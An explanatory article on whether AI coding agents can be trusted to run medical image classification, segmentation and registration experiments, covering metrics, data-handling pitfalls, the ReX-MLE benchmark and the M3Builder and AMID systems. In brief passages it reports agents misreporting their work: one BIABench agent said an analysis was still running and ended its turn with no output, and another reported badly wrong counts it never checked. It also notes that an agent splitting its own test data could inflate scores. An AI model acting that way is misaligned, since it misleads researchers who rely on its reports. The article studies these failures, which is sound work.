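# Automated medical imaging research: how far AI systems can be trusted to run classification, segmentation and registration experiments end to end

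## What a medical imaging experiment is and what it means to automate one

Medical image analysis uses computers to extract clinically useful information from images such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound, microscope slides and photographs of the skin. Most research in the field compares a new method with an established one, called the baseline. Researchers build a neural network around the new idea, train it on images that experts have labelled, and measure whether it outperforms the baseline. Training adjusts the millions of numbers inside the network until its output matches the labels.

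In automated medical imaging research, an AI agent does some or all of this work. An agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs code, reads the output and continues without a person directing each step. The software around the model that organises its search, memory and tools is called the scaffold. An autonomous research system consists of one or more agents that carry an experiment from dataset to result, and sometimes to a written paper, without human help.

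### Three tasks

Classification assigns a label to an image or a patient. For example, a model may label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "normal", usually by computing a score between 0 and 1 and comparing it to a threshold.

Segmentation marks which pixels, or voxels in a 3D scan, belong to a structure such as an organ or a lesion. Each voxel represents a small box of tissue. A clinic planning radiotherapy near the kidneys needs their outline on every slice, and drawing it by hand takes a specialist a long time.

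Deformable registration warps one image so that its anatomy lines up point by point with another. It is useful in radiotherapy because, over several weeks of treatment, a patient loses weight, the bladder fills and empties, and the tumour may shrink. To add up the dose each piece of tissue has absorbed, the clinic must know where the tissue on today's scan lay on the planning scan. The output is a displacement for every voxel, which no expert can draw by hand, so a registration experiment rarely has a complete set of correct answers to compare against.

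### One study from scan to claim

*TotalSegmentator MRI* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Berger and colleagues, 2024) describes an ordinary segmentation study that people ran from beginning to end. The researchers wanted a single tool to outline 80 anatomical structures on any type of MRI scan. They gathered 616 MRI examinations, most of them chosen at random from routine scans at University Hospital Basel, and added 527 CT examinations for variety. They excluded scans with metal artefacts or heavy motion, and patients under 18.

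The team then labeled the images. Two radiologists outlined structures in the first ten patients, the team trained a preliminary network on those outlines, and the radiologists corrected its output on further patients instead of starting from scratch. For some structures, a public model produced the first draft. The radiologists reviewed all 616 MRI examinations, but the reference standard still consists partly of machine drafts that a radiologist left unchanged. The paper argues that the final network was independent of the preliminary ones, which minimized bias in the test set. Some bias may remain, because the preliminary and final networks belong to the same family and could make similar errors, and because the study later compares the final network with MRSegmentator, one of the public models that drafted labels.

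In preprocessing, the team resampled the scans to a common resolution of 1.5 mm in each direction, although many of the originals had slices more than 6 mm thick. The team then divided the examinations by patient, with 1,088 for training and 55 MRI examinations for testing. Dividing by patient matters because two scans of one person look alike, so training a network on one and testing it on the other can overstate how well it works on new patients.

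Most studies divide their data into three parts. The network learns from the training data. Researchers use the validation data to make choices during development, such as which design to keep or when to stop training. They set the test data aside until the end and use them once to measure the final choice. The Basel team didn't need validation data because it used the default settings of nnU-Net, a program that configures a segmentation network automatically, and didn't search for better ones. When there is a search, the validation score tends to be too high, because the chosen model is whichever one happened to score best on those cases. Moris and Orlando (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?*, used a coding agent to develop models for public challenges, allowed up to 100 training runs for each challenge, and selected models by validation score. On the three tasks where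 the organisers keep the test labels secret, scores fell between validation and test from 0.732 to 0.691 for outlining tissue on slides, from 0.717 to 0.624 for finding cell nuclei, and from 0.528 to 0.490 for classifying skin lesions. Harder test cases may explain part of the drop.

The Basel study compared its new model with two baselines, MRSegmentator and an nnU-Net trained on data from AMOS, a public abdominal segmentation challenge. It used the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the expert outline to 1 for a perfect match. On the 55 Basel test scans, the new model scored 0.862 against MRSegmentator's 0.759, and 0.838 against the AMOS model's 0.560. Each comparison covered only the structures that both models support. Both differences were highly statistically significant, and on this basis the study reported that the new model "outperformed two other models".

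That claim depends on the test set. On 20 scans from the AMOS challenge, the order reverses, with the AMOS model scoring 0.907 and the new one 0.807. Each model does better than the other on its own dataset. The best neutral test in the study uses 20 scans from another challenge, CHAOS, where the new model leads by 0.865 to 0.730. The new model therefore still ranks first, but by about half the margin given in the abstract. Finding this requires no statistics, but someone has to think of using a third dataset.

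### U-Net, transformer and nnU-Net

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so each value it computes depends on a small neighbourhood. For classification, it can shrink the image step by step until one label is left, but shrinking discards the exact positions that segmentation needs. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) addresses this with a network in two parts. The contracting part halves the image's width and height at each level while doubling the number of feature maps. The expanding part enlarges the result again, and at every level a direct link brings in finer detail from the matching level of the contracting part. The output is a class for each pixel. For one task, 30 microscope images were enough to train the network because the team added copies with random elastic distortions. The U-Net remains the standard design for segmentation.

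A transformer first cuts the image into patches. For every pair of patches it computes an attention weight, a number that sets how much the content of one patch contributes to the updated description of the other. A single layer can therefore use information from the top of a lung to update the description of the bottom, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to do this. Smaller patches require much more computation, because halving the patch edge in a 3D scan gives eight times as many patches and 64 times as many pairs. Many medical designs therefore restrict attention to smaller windows or combine it with convolutions.

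nnU-Net adds no new network at all, and its name stands for "no new net". Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, started from the hypothesis that a basic U-Net is hard to beat if somebody sets up everything around it properly. Their program measures the dataset (image sizes, voxel spacing, the proportions of the classes) and applies fixed rules to choose the preprocessing, the patch size and the depth of the network. By default it trains three versions: one in 2D, one in 3D at full resolution, and a 3D cascade in which a second network refines the rough output of a first. It picks among them by five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the training cases takes one turn as validation data. The result set a new best score on 29 of 49 segmentation targets from international challenges. When the same team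 looked at the entries to a 2019 kidney tumour challenge, those with the winner's type of architecture were spread over the entire ranking. An experiment that pits a carefully tuned new network against a carelessly configured U-Net may therefore measure mostly the care.

### Dice, HD95 and AUROC

Let M be the set of voxels that an expert marked and P the set that the network predicted. *FastSurfer-HypVINN* (2023), a paper on segmenting the hypothalamus, gives the usual definition:

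Dice = 2 × |M ∩ P| / (|M| + |P|)

Dice is twice the volume shared by the lesion and the prediction, divided by the sum of their volumes. Suppose a lesion has 100 voxels, the prediction has 90, and they share 80. Dice is then 2 × 80 / 190 = 0.84. The network has missed 20 lesion voxels and marked 10 healthy ones as lesion.

The meaning of a Dice score depends on the size of the structure. The same boundary error, a sideways shift of one voxel, reduces Dice to 0.67 for a cube of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels but only to 0.97 for a cube of 30 × 30 × 30. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) show in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* that predictions with very different outlines can also have the same Dice score, and that a prediction that finds only one of three structures can score higher than one that finds all three.

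Researchers therefore often report a distance as well. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on either boundary to the nearest point on the other, so one stray voxel can make it very large. HD95 uses the 95th percentile of these distances instead of the maximum, which excludes the most extreme ones. For both metrics, lower is better, 0 is the best possible value, and there is no fixed upper limit.

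Two papers that report HD95 may have computed different things. *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) pools the distances from both directions and takes the 95th percentile of the pool, while *FastSurfer-HypVINN* takes the 95th percentile in each direction and keeps the larger. Suppose two boundaries of 100 points each are 1 mm apart everywhere, except that 8 of the predicted points belong to a false island 20 mm away. Those 8 points are 8% of the predicted boundary but only 4% of the pool, so HD95 is 20 mm when computed per direction and 1 mm when pooled. *MeshMetrics* (2025) points out that even with the formula settled, turning a distance between continuous boundaries into a calculation on voxels takes several steps that programmers can get wrong, whereas Dice is easy to compute reliably. An agent that writes its own scoring code has to make all these choices, and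 so does anyone who compares its result with a published one.

Classification needs other measures. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the model flags a patient. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a single threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

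A model can rank sick patients above healthy ones reliably, and so have a high AUROC, but still misclassify many of them at a given threshold. *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on image classifiers, took a pneumonia model trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou and tested it on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. AUROC was still 0.949, but accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5% because the old threshold flagged two in five healthy people (59.4% specificity). When a disease is rare, most alarms can be false even if the model's error rates are low. If 10 people in 1,000 are sick, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. AUROC does not reflect this problem, since it would be the same on a ward where half the patients are sick.

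### How much of the work a system does

nnU-Net already automates part of an experiment. So does AutoML, short for automated machine learning, which searches over settings or network designs for the combination that scores best. Both choose from a menu that people wrote in advance. They can choose badly, but a person has fixed the division of the data and the scoring code, and the search leaves those alone.

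A coding agent receives a dataset, a task and a metric, and writes its own program instead of choosing from a fixed menu. This often includes the code that loads the scans, splits them and computes the validation score. The agent can therefore adapt to datasets that a fixed menu would not cover, but it can also make any mistake that a programmer can. AMID, the system that Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development*, works this way, as do the general agents that the benchmark ReX-MLE tests on 20 imaging challenges. Moris and Orlando gave their agent less autonomy. It read the literature, wrote the task-specific code and proposed each experiment, while a researcher started every stage, reviewed the agent's output and launched the training runs.

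Some systems also choose the research question and write the paper. The best-known is The AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. A user names a subfield of machine learning. The system generates ideas, discards those too close to existing work, runs the experiments, writes the manuscript and reviews it. The team submitted three manuscripts to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so the unfiltered system's success rate must be lower. In medical imaging the nearest equivalent is Camyla, which Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) built to turn segmentation datasets into finished manuscripts with no human input after the start.

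Published scales of autonomy make finer distinctions, and their numbers do not match. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) places a system that runs experiments and uses the results to choose the next ones at level 3, provided a person has fixed the question. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) places such a system at level 4. The first paper also warns that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system, the highest, produces trivial or incorrect work. This warning applies to any such scale.

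### Four things that trust can mean

At a minimum, the code in an automated experiment should run and produce valid output. This means that the program finishes, every test case has a prediction, and the files are in the format the scoring software requires. Because software can check all of this, this kind of trust is the easiest to establish and also the most likely to be mistaken for other kinds.

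It is harder to tell whether the comparison is fair. The new method and the baseline need the same data and comparable tuning. There must be no leakage of information about the test cases to the model or its developers. The difference in results must also be larger than chance could produce. Moris and Orlando acknowledge that they used a single random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), gave no confidence intervals, and did not compare their agent with human developers or AutoML on an equal computing budget. Their models ran and placed respectably on public leaderboards, sixth of 15 teams on two tracks, but it is not yet known whether the agent's method beats the alternatives.

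Another team can reproduce a result in more than one sense. *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (2022) distinguishes exact reproducibility, where identical code, data and seeds give identical numbers, from statistical reproducibility, where a new sample of patients from the same population gives compatible numbers. Exact reproducibility protects against invented or misreported numbers but not against a faulty experiment, because a rerun repeats the fault.

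Doctors care whether a result holds on new patients from other hospitals and other scanners, and often it does not. The *NeuroPlast* paper also tested a skin cancer model from Vienna on images from Barcelona, and the share of melanomas it caught fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review in which most models did worse on outside data. In almost a quarter of the studies, performance fell by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that has only one hospital's scans cannot check for this, however well it works, unless somebody gives it data from elsewhere.

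A false result can reach patients because the 510(k) pathway, the usual American route to market, does not require prospective testing on people, as *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* puts 78% of the cleared devices in radiology. More often, a false result leads other researchers to spend months building on a method that was never better. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined papers from a leading 2023 conference, nearly all by human teams. They estimated that in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, the claimed improvement had a more than 5% chance of being false.

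## How general coding agents failed to build imaging pipelines

In late 2025, general coding agents could usually turn a folder of medical scans into predictions in the required format, but the predictions were often very poor. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2025) had three agents each attempt 20 imaging tasks. The scoring software accepted submissions from 57 of the 60 runs, but 32 of those 57 ranked below every human entry in the comparison. Newer systems have since overtaken these results. In July 2026, the same month Kenia and colleagues presented the benchmark at a conference, Liu and colleagues reported higher scores on 19 of the 20 tasks.

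A submission can be valid but useless because most steps between a scan file and a finished mask can go wrong without an error message.

### From a scan file to an accepted mask

Hospital scanners save images in DICOM, a format that often spreads one scan over hundreds of files, one per slice. Researchers usually convert these to NIfTI, which keeps the whole volume in one file with a short header. Pathology slides come in whole-slide formats, and a single image can exceed a billion pixels. An agent has to find software that reads the format, match every image to its label and remove damaged cases. *FedAgentBench* (2025), which tested agents on setting up training across several hospitals, found that the agents often skipped the cleaning and missed small mismatches between class labels and the folder names of skin image collections. Such errors are hard to detect from a model's results, because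 a few wrong labels can lower its score just as a slightly harder dataset would.

Once a program has loaded a scan, it holds an array of numbers, and a position in the array does not reveal a position in the body. For that the program needs the affine, a matrix in the file header that combines the voxel size, the rotation of the scan and its offset from the centre of the scanner:

position in mm = M × (voxel indices) + offset

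*Coordinate systems and affines*, a page in the manual for NiBabel, a Python library for reading medical image files, compares two scans of one head from the same session. The middle voxel of the first scan has indices (26, 30, 16), and the scan's affine maps that voxel to a point 4.2 mm behind and 8.5 mm above the centre of the magnet. The same point in the second scan is at about voxel (28, 32, 36), but the middle of the second array is at (28, 33, 27.5). A program that ignored the affines and aligned the arrays by their centres would be off by almost nine voxels vertically without raising an error.

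Differing sign conventions for coordinates also cause errors. According to 3D Slicer's *Coordinate systems*, coordinates in DICOM and the ITK toolkit increase towards the patient's left and back, while in other software they increase towards the right and front. The point (40, −20, 10) in one convention is (−40, 20, 10) in the other. An agent that reads the scan with one library and writes the mask with another can place the left kidney on the patient's right side.

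People also make this mistake. In *Beware (Surprisingly Common) Left-Right Flips in Your MRI Data*, Glen, Taylor and colleagues (2020) found systematic flips in all three large public brain MRI collections they examined, and the maintainers confirmed them. A flipped brain is hard to spot because the two halves look alike. To detect flips, they align two scans of the same person twice, once as they are and once with one scan mirrored, and see which alignment fits better. The check takes about a minute and gave the right answer for all 178 people they tried it on, though it can't detect the error if both scans are flipped.

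Even good software leaves some data checks to the user. nnU-Net's *simpleitk reader writer*, the code that loads the scans, stops the program if the input images differ in voxel spacing. If they differ in direction, it only prints a warning that leaves the user to decide whether this is a problem, so an agent that doesn't read its log will train anyway.

Masks need to be resampled differently from images. ITKIT's *dataset structure*, the documentation of another imaging toolkit, requires a mask to have the same dimensions as its scan and describes its values as class numbers, for example 0 for background, 1 for liver and 2 for tumour. Resampling an image to a new voxel size normally averages neighbouring values. Averaging a mask this way turns the border between tumour (2) and background (0) into a thin shell of liver (1), and the result is still a valid mask.

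Memory is another problem. A CT scan with 300 slices of 512 × 512 pixels has 79 million voxels. If the first layer of a U-Net computes 32 feature maps at full resolution, those values alone take about 10 GB in standard precision, and training has to keep several such layers in memory at once. Programs therefore cut the scan into patches, process them separately and stitch the predictions together. An agent that skips this may run out of memory, which is easy to notice. It may instead shrink the scan until it fits, and then the code runs but the small vessels are lost.

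Training has to finish within the time limit, and a barely trained network writes masks in the same format as a good one. Some runs produce no output at all. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark on microscope images, describes an agent that wrote a complete 211-line program in about three minutes, said the analysis was still running on all 96 samples, and ended its turn. The run scored zero because the required file was missing.

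Finally, the mask has to go back onto the grid that the scoring software uses. It isn't always clear which grid that is. In *Data resampling*, function2 (2024), a human participant in a public challenge, had to ask the organisers whether they would evaluate on the original scans or on the resampled copies they had handed out. A mask on the wrong grid may have the wrong size, and the software can then reject it. If the sizes match, the software compares the wrong voxels and reports a low score.

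*Towards a Virtual Neuroscientist* (2026), a paper on an agent for brain scans, has a category for code that runs without crashing but carries out the wrong procedure. Such errors seem to be common. *Imaging-101* (2026) tested agents on computing images from raw measurements and traced 42.1% of failures to numerical conventions that differed from those of the reference solution, and only 19.0% to wrong algorithms or formulas. In the benchmark *AutoMedBench* (2026), 38.1% of the tagged errors were submission errors, 37.7% were missing or faulty verification, and 0.9% were misunderstandings of the task. These shares exclude training errors because the benchmark's rules, published on UC Santa Cruz and NVIDIA's project website, *Towards Medical AutoResearch*, forbid training.

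Many of these errors would be visible to anyone who looked at the output. In another *BIABench* run, the agent reported measuring 1,609 cell nuclei in 27 image stacks. The true count was about eight times higher, and the program had undercounted because it merged neighbouring nuclei. The agent had saved 27 pictures with its outlines drawn over the cells, which would have shown the problem, but it never opened them.

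### The ReX-MLE benchmark

Kenia and colleagues took their 20 tasks from ten competitions on Grand Challenge, a website that hosts medical imaging contests. Eleven tasks involve segmentation, five detection (drawing a box around a structure, or locating individual cells or teeth), two classification and two image quality. For each task, the agent received a description, labelled training data, unlabelled test data, a sample submission and a script for scoring its own attempts. It had 24 hours to work without human help on an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

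All three agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 in the main experiment. They differ in how they search:

- AIDE writes candidate programs, builds on the best one so far and uses error messages to repair it.
- ML-Master keeps several lines of work open and divides its effort between those that look promising and those it has hardly explored.
- R&D-Agent has one module that proposes strategies and another that writes and debugs the code.

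Their developers built them for machine learning in general, with no special support for medical file formats or imaging libraries.

To compare the agents with people, Kenia and colleagues collected the ten best human entries for each task, or as many as there were. They ranked the agent against these entries on every metric the competition used and averaged the ranks:

percentile = 1 − (mean rank − 1) / number of human entries

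With ten human entries, a mean rank of 1 gives 100% and a mean rank of 11 gives 0%. A human team in eleventh place on every metric would also get 0%, so the figure isn't a comparison between agents and the average participant.

Averaging over metrics also has some odd effects. In outlining brain arteries on MRI, AIDE found almost nothing (Dice 0.01) but scored 10%, while R&D-Agent reached a Dice of 0.50 and scored 0%. AIDE ranked sixth on a metric that penalises wrong contacts between vessels, probably because a nearly empty mask has few contacts of any kind. R&D-Agent's best score, 58% on an MRI tumour task, came with a Dice of 0.28, against 0.53 for the top human entry. It ranked ninth on Dice but first on HD95 and one other metric.

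### What the agents scored

The mean percentiles were 12.15 for R&D-Agent, 9.05 for AIDE and 4.53 for ML-Master. (The last figure appears to be an average over 19 tasks. Over all 20 it is 4.3.) The raw scores are easier to interpret:

| Task | AIDE | ML-Master | R&D-Agent | Top human entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aorta on CT (SEG.A), Dice | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Stroke lesions on MRI (ISLES'22), Dice | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
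| Melanoma tissue on slides (PUMA, track 1), Dice | failed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Brain arteries on CT (TopCoW), Dice | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Box around the same arteries on CT (TopCoW), IoU | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| CT image quality (LDCT-IQA), combined score | 2.62 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Ultrasound enhancement (USenhance), local correlation | 0.11 | 0.13 | failed | 0.91 |

Even a poorly tuned network should find most of the aorta in the SEG.A scans, because it is the body's largest artery and a contrast agent makes it stand out. A Dice of 0.02 or less looks more like the result of a misplaced mask or a network that hardly trained. The median boundary distance, 828 for R&D-Agent against 2.6 for the top human entry, also suggests this. An agent could do the task, since Liu and colleagues' system later scored 0.91 on it.

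The two TopCoW rows in the table use the same kind of scan. IoU (intersection over union) is the volume two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. R&D-Agent came fairly close to the top human entry at placing a box but fell far behind at outlining the vessels. Because heads lie in similar positions in the scanner, even a box of average position and size may overlap well with the correct one.

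Output format also seems to matter. The agents came closest to the top human score on CT image quality, the only one of the 20 tasks where the submission is just a single table. The others also require separate prediction files.

Some middling scores may reflect no skill. One TopCoW classification task is to identify which arteries are present in a ring at the base of the brain. AIDE had an accuracy of 0.33 on this task, which put it at the 33rd percentile. Liu and colleagues' later system also scored 0.33, and they found that it had predicted a fixed anatomical pattern instead of using the scan. AIDE may have done something similar.

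The human scores come from the competitions' own test sets, which the organisers have not released, so ReX-MLE splits the public training data again. The agents therefore had fewer cases to learn from than the human teams and were tested on different ones. This could explain part of a gap like 0.70 against 0.79, but not one like 0.02 against 0.92. Kenia and colleagues also acknowledge a possible bias in the agents' favour, since the language models' training data may have included published solutions to these competitions.

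### Knowledge, time or the language model

To find out why the agents did so badly, Kenia and colleagues first looked at how they worked. Most of the time the agents used only 10–20% of the processor's memory, and they ran experiments one after another where a human team would run several in parallel. The researchers also had GPT-5 read the logs of all 60 runs and mark which of 13 habits of competition winners each agent had shown. R&D-Agent scored 0.66 for using domain knowledge, far above the other two. All three scored at or near zero for combining several networks, tuning data augmentation (making altered copies of training images) and using outside data.

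This analysis is weaker evidence than the scores because GPT-5 judged runs it had driven itself and, by the paper's own account, the method lacks the depth of an expert's reading. R&D-Agent may also have rated higher here partly because its strategy-proposing module leaves more in the log for a judge to find. An agent could show a habit without carrying it out well, as R&D-Agent did when it used the most domain knowledge by this count but still scored 0.00 on the aorta.

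Kenia and colleagues tested more directly whether the agents lacked knowledge by supplying it. MLE-bench, an earlier benchmark built from contests on the data science site Kaggle, contains 11 medical imaging tasks. On the easiest, detecting cancer in tissue images, the agents scored between 0.981 and 0.990 AUROC, about the same as the human reference of 0.983. On HuBMAP, a tissue segmentation task, no agent scored above a Dice of 0.133, compared with 0.948 for the human reference. For the ten tasks where the winning team had published a report on its method, the researchers gave the agents that report and ran them again.

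Giving the agents reports on winning methods made little difference. Across the 30 pairs of runs, the score improved in 9, got worse in 16 and stayed the same in 5. The paper concludes that the agents lacked the engineering skill to implement a method even when given a description of it. That fits the segmentation results. Several agents scored close to zero there although their training scripts were correct, which suggests that the fault lay in the data handling or the output. But the reports contained no complete code, and winning methods are often large and slow to train. An agent that tried to copy one might have run out of time where a simpler method would have finished.

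To test whether more time helped, Kenia and colleagues gave the agents 72 hours on four of the tasks, instead of the 24 hours allowed in the main experiment. On those tasks, ML-Master's mean percentile rose from 0 to 14.5 and R&D-Agent's from 25 to 33.25, while AIDE's fell from 16.5 to 6.25. Most of R&D-Agent's gain came from the image quality task. Kenia and colleagues call the overall improvement minimal, but the percentiles don't reflect all of it. On the stroke lesion task, ML-Master's Dice rose from 0.00 to 0.36 while its percentile stayed at 0. R&D-Agent's percentile on that task rose to 25, although its Dice was only 0.04.

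Changing the language model had a larger effect on the same task. ML-Master's Dice score on stroke lesions was 0.00 with GPT-5, 0.46 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 0.65 with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The top human entry scored 0.79. AIDE's score rose from 0.04 to 0.45 with Claude, but AIDE failed with Gemini. The paper nevertheless describes the model's effect as "second-order relative to structural agent limitations" and notes that a Dice of 0.65 reaches only the 25th percentile.

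That argument relies too much on the percentile. R&D-Agent got the same 25% on the same task with a Dice of 0.04. ML-Master's Dice rose from 0.00 to 0.65 with no change to its scaffold, which means it went from a pipeline that doesn't work to one that works but needs improvement.

The other three tasks better support the paper's claim. No model was best on every task. Claude did best on stroke lesions and worst on image quality, where AIDE's score fell from 2.62 to 1.12 and ML-Master failed. On finding diseased teeth in dental X-rays (DENTEX), the best result with any model was 0.20, half the top human score. The paper reports only one score for each combination of agent, model and task, so it's hard to tell how much of any difference is due to chance.

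Two later results help separate the effect of the model from that of the rest of the setup. Liu and colleagues reran the three agents with GPT-5.5, a newer model. This was enough to get the melanoma tissue pipeline working. The agents scored between 0.39 and 0.52, whereas two of them had previously scored 0.00 and the third had failed. On the dental task, their scores stayed between 0.06 and 0.08.

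Moris and Orlando, however, reached 0.691 on melanoma tissue with Claude Sonnet 4, which is older than any of the models Kenia and colleagues tried. Kenia and colleagues had suggested that the agents failed on this task because they could not handle enormous slide images, but Moris and Orlando developed their model on an Apple computer chip. Their agent had a ready-made framework for training and evaluation, as well as a human supervisor, and with that support it did better than GPT-5.5 had done in any of the three general agents. The scaffold and supervision clearly matter a great deal, but calling the model second-order understates its role in segmentation, where it could decide whether an agent produced a working pipeline at all.

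## What imaging tools and an independent reviewer add

### M3Builder and its templates

Ten months before Kenia and colleagues published ReX-MLE, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reported in *M3Builder* that their system for building imaging models succeeded in 94.29% of its runs. They gave its agents working imaging code to start from. The agents' workspace contains dataset descriptions, eight functions for handling files and running scripts, and a code template for each of four jobs: outlining organs, finding anomalies, diagnosing disease and writing radiology reports. The templates build on nnU-Net and on the training code of the Transformers software library.

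Four agents divide the work. The Task Manager picks a dataset and writes a plan. The Data Engineer converts the files and splits them into training and test sets. The Module Architect writes the code that loads the scans and chooses a network from the template. The Model Trainer starts the training, reads the error messages and edits the code until the run finishes.

Feng and colleagues set 14 tasks and ran each five times, allowing up to 100 actions per run. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 66 of the 70 runs (94%) succeeded, meaning they produced a trained model whose test performance fell within "an acceptable range". That definition includes no figure and no comparison with human competitors, so the 94% can't be compared with the ReX-MLE percentiles. The Data Engineer also splits the data into training and test sets itself. If it carelessly put scans of one patient in both sets, the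 test score would rise and the run would be more likely to pass. Kenia and colleagues suspect that the result mostly reflects problems a template can solve. That is plausible for organ segmentation, where nnU-Net's automatic settings already do well.

The templates were not enough by themselves. When Feng and colleagues put five other coding systems into the same workspace, the best of them completed 11 of 28 runs, against 23 of 28 for M3Builder. M3Builder fell to 6 of 28 when it could not repair its code after an error, and to 11 of 28 when a single agent filled all four roles. No test removed the templates, so their contribution is unknown. The language model mattered at least as much as the design. With the same templates and four roles, GPT-4o completed 57 of 70 runs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 completed 3 each.

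### How AMID runs an experiment

AMID, which Liu and colleagues presented in July 2026, also relies on existing imaging software, but it chooses the software after examining the data. Before any training, it writes a profile of the dataset. The profile covers the size, voxel spacing and orientation of the scans, whether their affines are consistent, how much of each mask is foreground, how many examples each class has, and whether several images come from one patient. It also includes whether a higher or lower score is better and which files the submission must contain.

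The profile narrows the choice of method. Thin vessels in a 3D scan call for training on patches and a final step that keeps the branches connected. Microscope slides call for tiles and a way to handle differences in staining. AMID looks for suitable methods in a local library, which includes nnU-Net and the imaging toolkit MONAI, and in a registry of medical models that other groups have trained on large image collections. Liu and colleagues call each resulting route a "method lane". Each lane describes the idea, the features of the data that favour it, the software it needs, a rough training budget and how it is likely to fail. If a method has only a paper and no working code, AMID ranks it lower, keeps it as a fallback or drops it.

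In the first stage, broad exploration, several worker agents try different lanes in parallel, each in its own copy of the code. The aim is to get comparable results from all the main lanes before spending most of the budget on one. If a worker stops improving, a manager program interrupts it and makes it write down what it is trying, what evidence it has and when it would give up.

Workers can't approve their own results. A worker submits a frozen version of its code along with its score, predictions and logs, and a separate reviewer examines that version outside the worker's session. The reviewer checks that:

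- the worker carried out the plan it had proposed;
- the score comes from the agreed validation split;
- the code computes the right metric, in the right direction;
- the prediction files are complete and don't duplicate an earlier submission;
- the files can be traced back to the code.

An attempt that fails stays in the shared log, where other workers can learn from it, but its score doesn't count. Suppose one worker reports a Dice of 0.85 on a single easy fifth of the validation data and another reports 0.78 averaged over all five fifths. A search guided only by scores would use the rest of its budget on the first method.

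Once the main lanes have enough accepted results and have stopped improving, the manager promotes the best candidate, sometimes with a runner-up of a different kind. In the second stage, selective exploitation, workers no longer look for new methods. Some tune the promoted candidate or combine several versions of it. Others repair attempts that scored well but failed a check, or prepare the final files. The same review applies, and AMID's final submission must come from an accepted attempt.

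### Results on the ReX-MLE tasks

Liu and colleagues ran AMID on all 20 tasks with GPT-5.5, using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They allowed the same 24 hours as Kenia and colleagues but used a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. AMID produced a valid submission for every task, and on 19 of them it beat the best score that the three earlier agents had reached with GPT-5.

The largest gain was on the aorta (SEG.A), where AMID's Dice of 0.91 almost equalled the top human entry's 0.92. On stroke lesions (ISLES'22), Dice rose from 0.04 to 0.71, compared with 0.79 for the top human entry. For both tasks AMID used an nnU-Net-style pipeline and did some cleanup of the masks. Kenia and colleagues noted that general agents often overlook nnU-Net because they can't judge when it is relevant. Much of the improvement on these two tasks may therefore come from choosing well-known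 software and running it properly.

For microscope slides, AMID used models pretrained on large pathology collections. On melanoma tissue, it left one such model, UNI, unchanged and trained only small networks on its output, which gave a Dice score of 0.56. For cell nuclei, it used one pretrained model to find candidate nuclei and trained a simple classifier to sort them. If an agent instead trains a network from scratch on a few hundred images, the network has to learn everything from those images.

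The other gains vary a lot, and seven of the 19 are smaller than 0.10, including one of 0.01 on placing a box around the brain arteries on CT. Liu and colleagues report one score per task, so differences that small may be due to chance. The earlier agents also did better with other language models than with GPT-5. ML-Master reached 0.65 on stroke lesions with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which would cut AMID's lead there from 0.67 to 0.06. On classifying the brain arteries on CT, AIDE scored 0.35 with Gemini 3 Pro, slightly more than AMID's 0.33.

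AMID did badly on both artery classification tasks. On the MRI version, its accuracy was 0.46 for the front of the arterial ring and 0.17 for the back. These labels depend on tiny connecting vessels, and a mask can overlap well with the arteries as a whole while missing the contact that determines the label.

AMID also failed at ultrasound enhancement, with a local correlation of 0.19 against 0.91 for the top human entry. Its search method may be part of the reason. Some of the candidate methods train two networks against each other, and these were unstable and slow to improve at first, so AMID dropped them for a steadier network that ended up performing poorly. Any search that eliminates candidates early will tend to favour methods that learn quickly, which is a disadvantage in a field where good networks often train for days.

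### Finding diseased teeth

The dental task, DENTEX, is the clearest case of AMID finding an approach that the other agents missed. It uses panoramic X-rays, which show both jaws in one image. For each diseased tooth, the model must draw a box around it, name the quadrant of the mouth, number the tooth within that quadrant and give a diagnosis. Dentists write the quadrant and number as two digits, so the first molar on the upper left is tooth 26.

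The metric is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the model finds most of the diseased teeth and the boxes it is most confident about are correct. A box is correct if it has the right label and overlaps enough with the expert's box.

An ordinary object detector treats every label as a separate visual category, but a lower left premolar looks much like a lower right one, and the surest way to tell them apart is by their position in the jaw. AMID's final solution therefore uses YOLOv8, a general-purpose detector, to draw a box around each tooth, and a second program to work out the tooth's quadrant and number. The second program compares the positions of the boxes with a template of the dental arch and also uses some rules learned from the training data.

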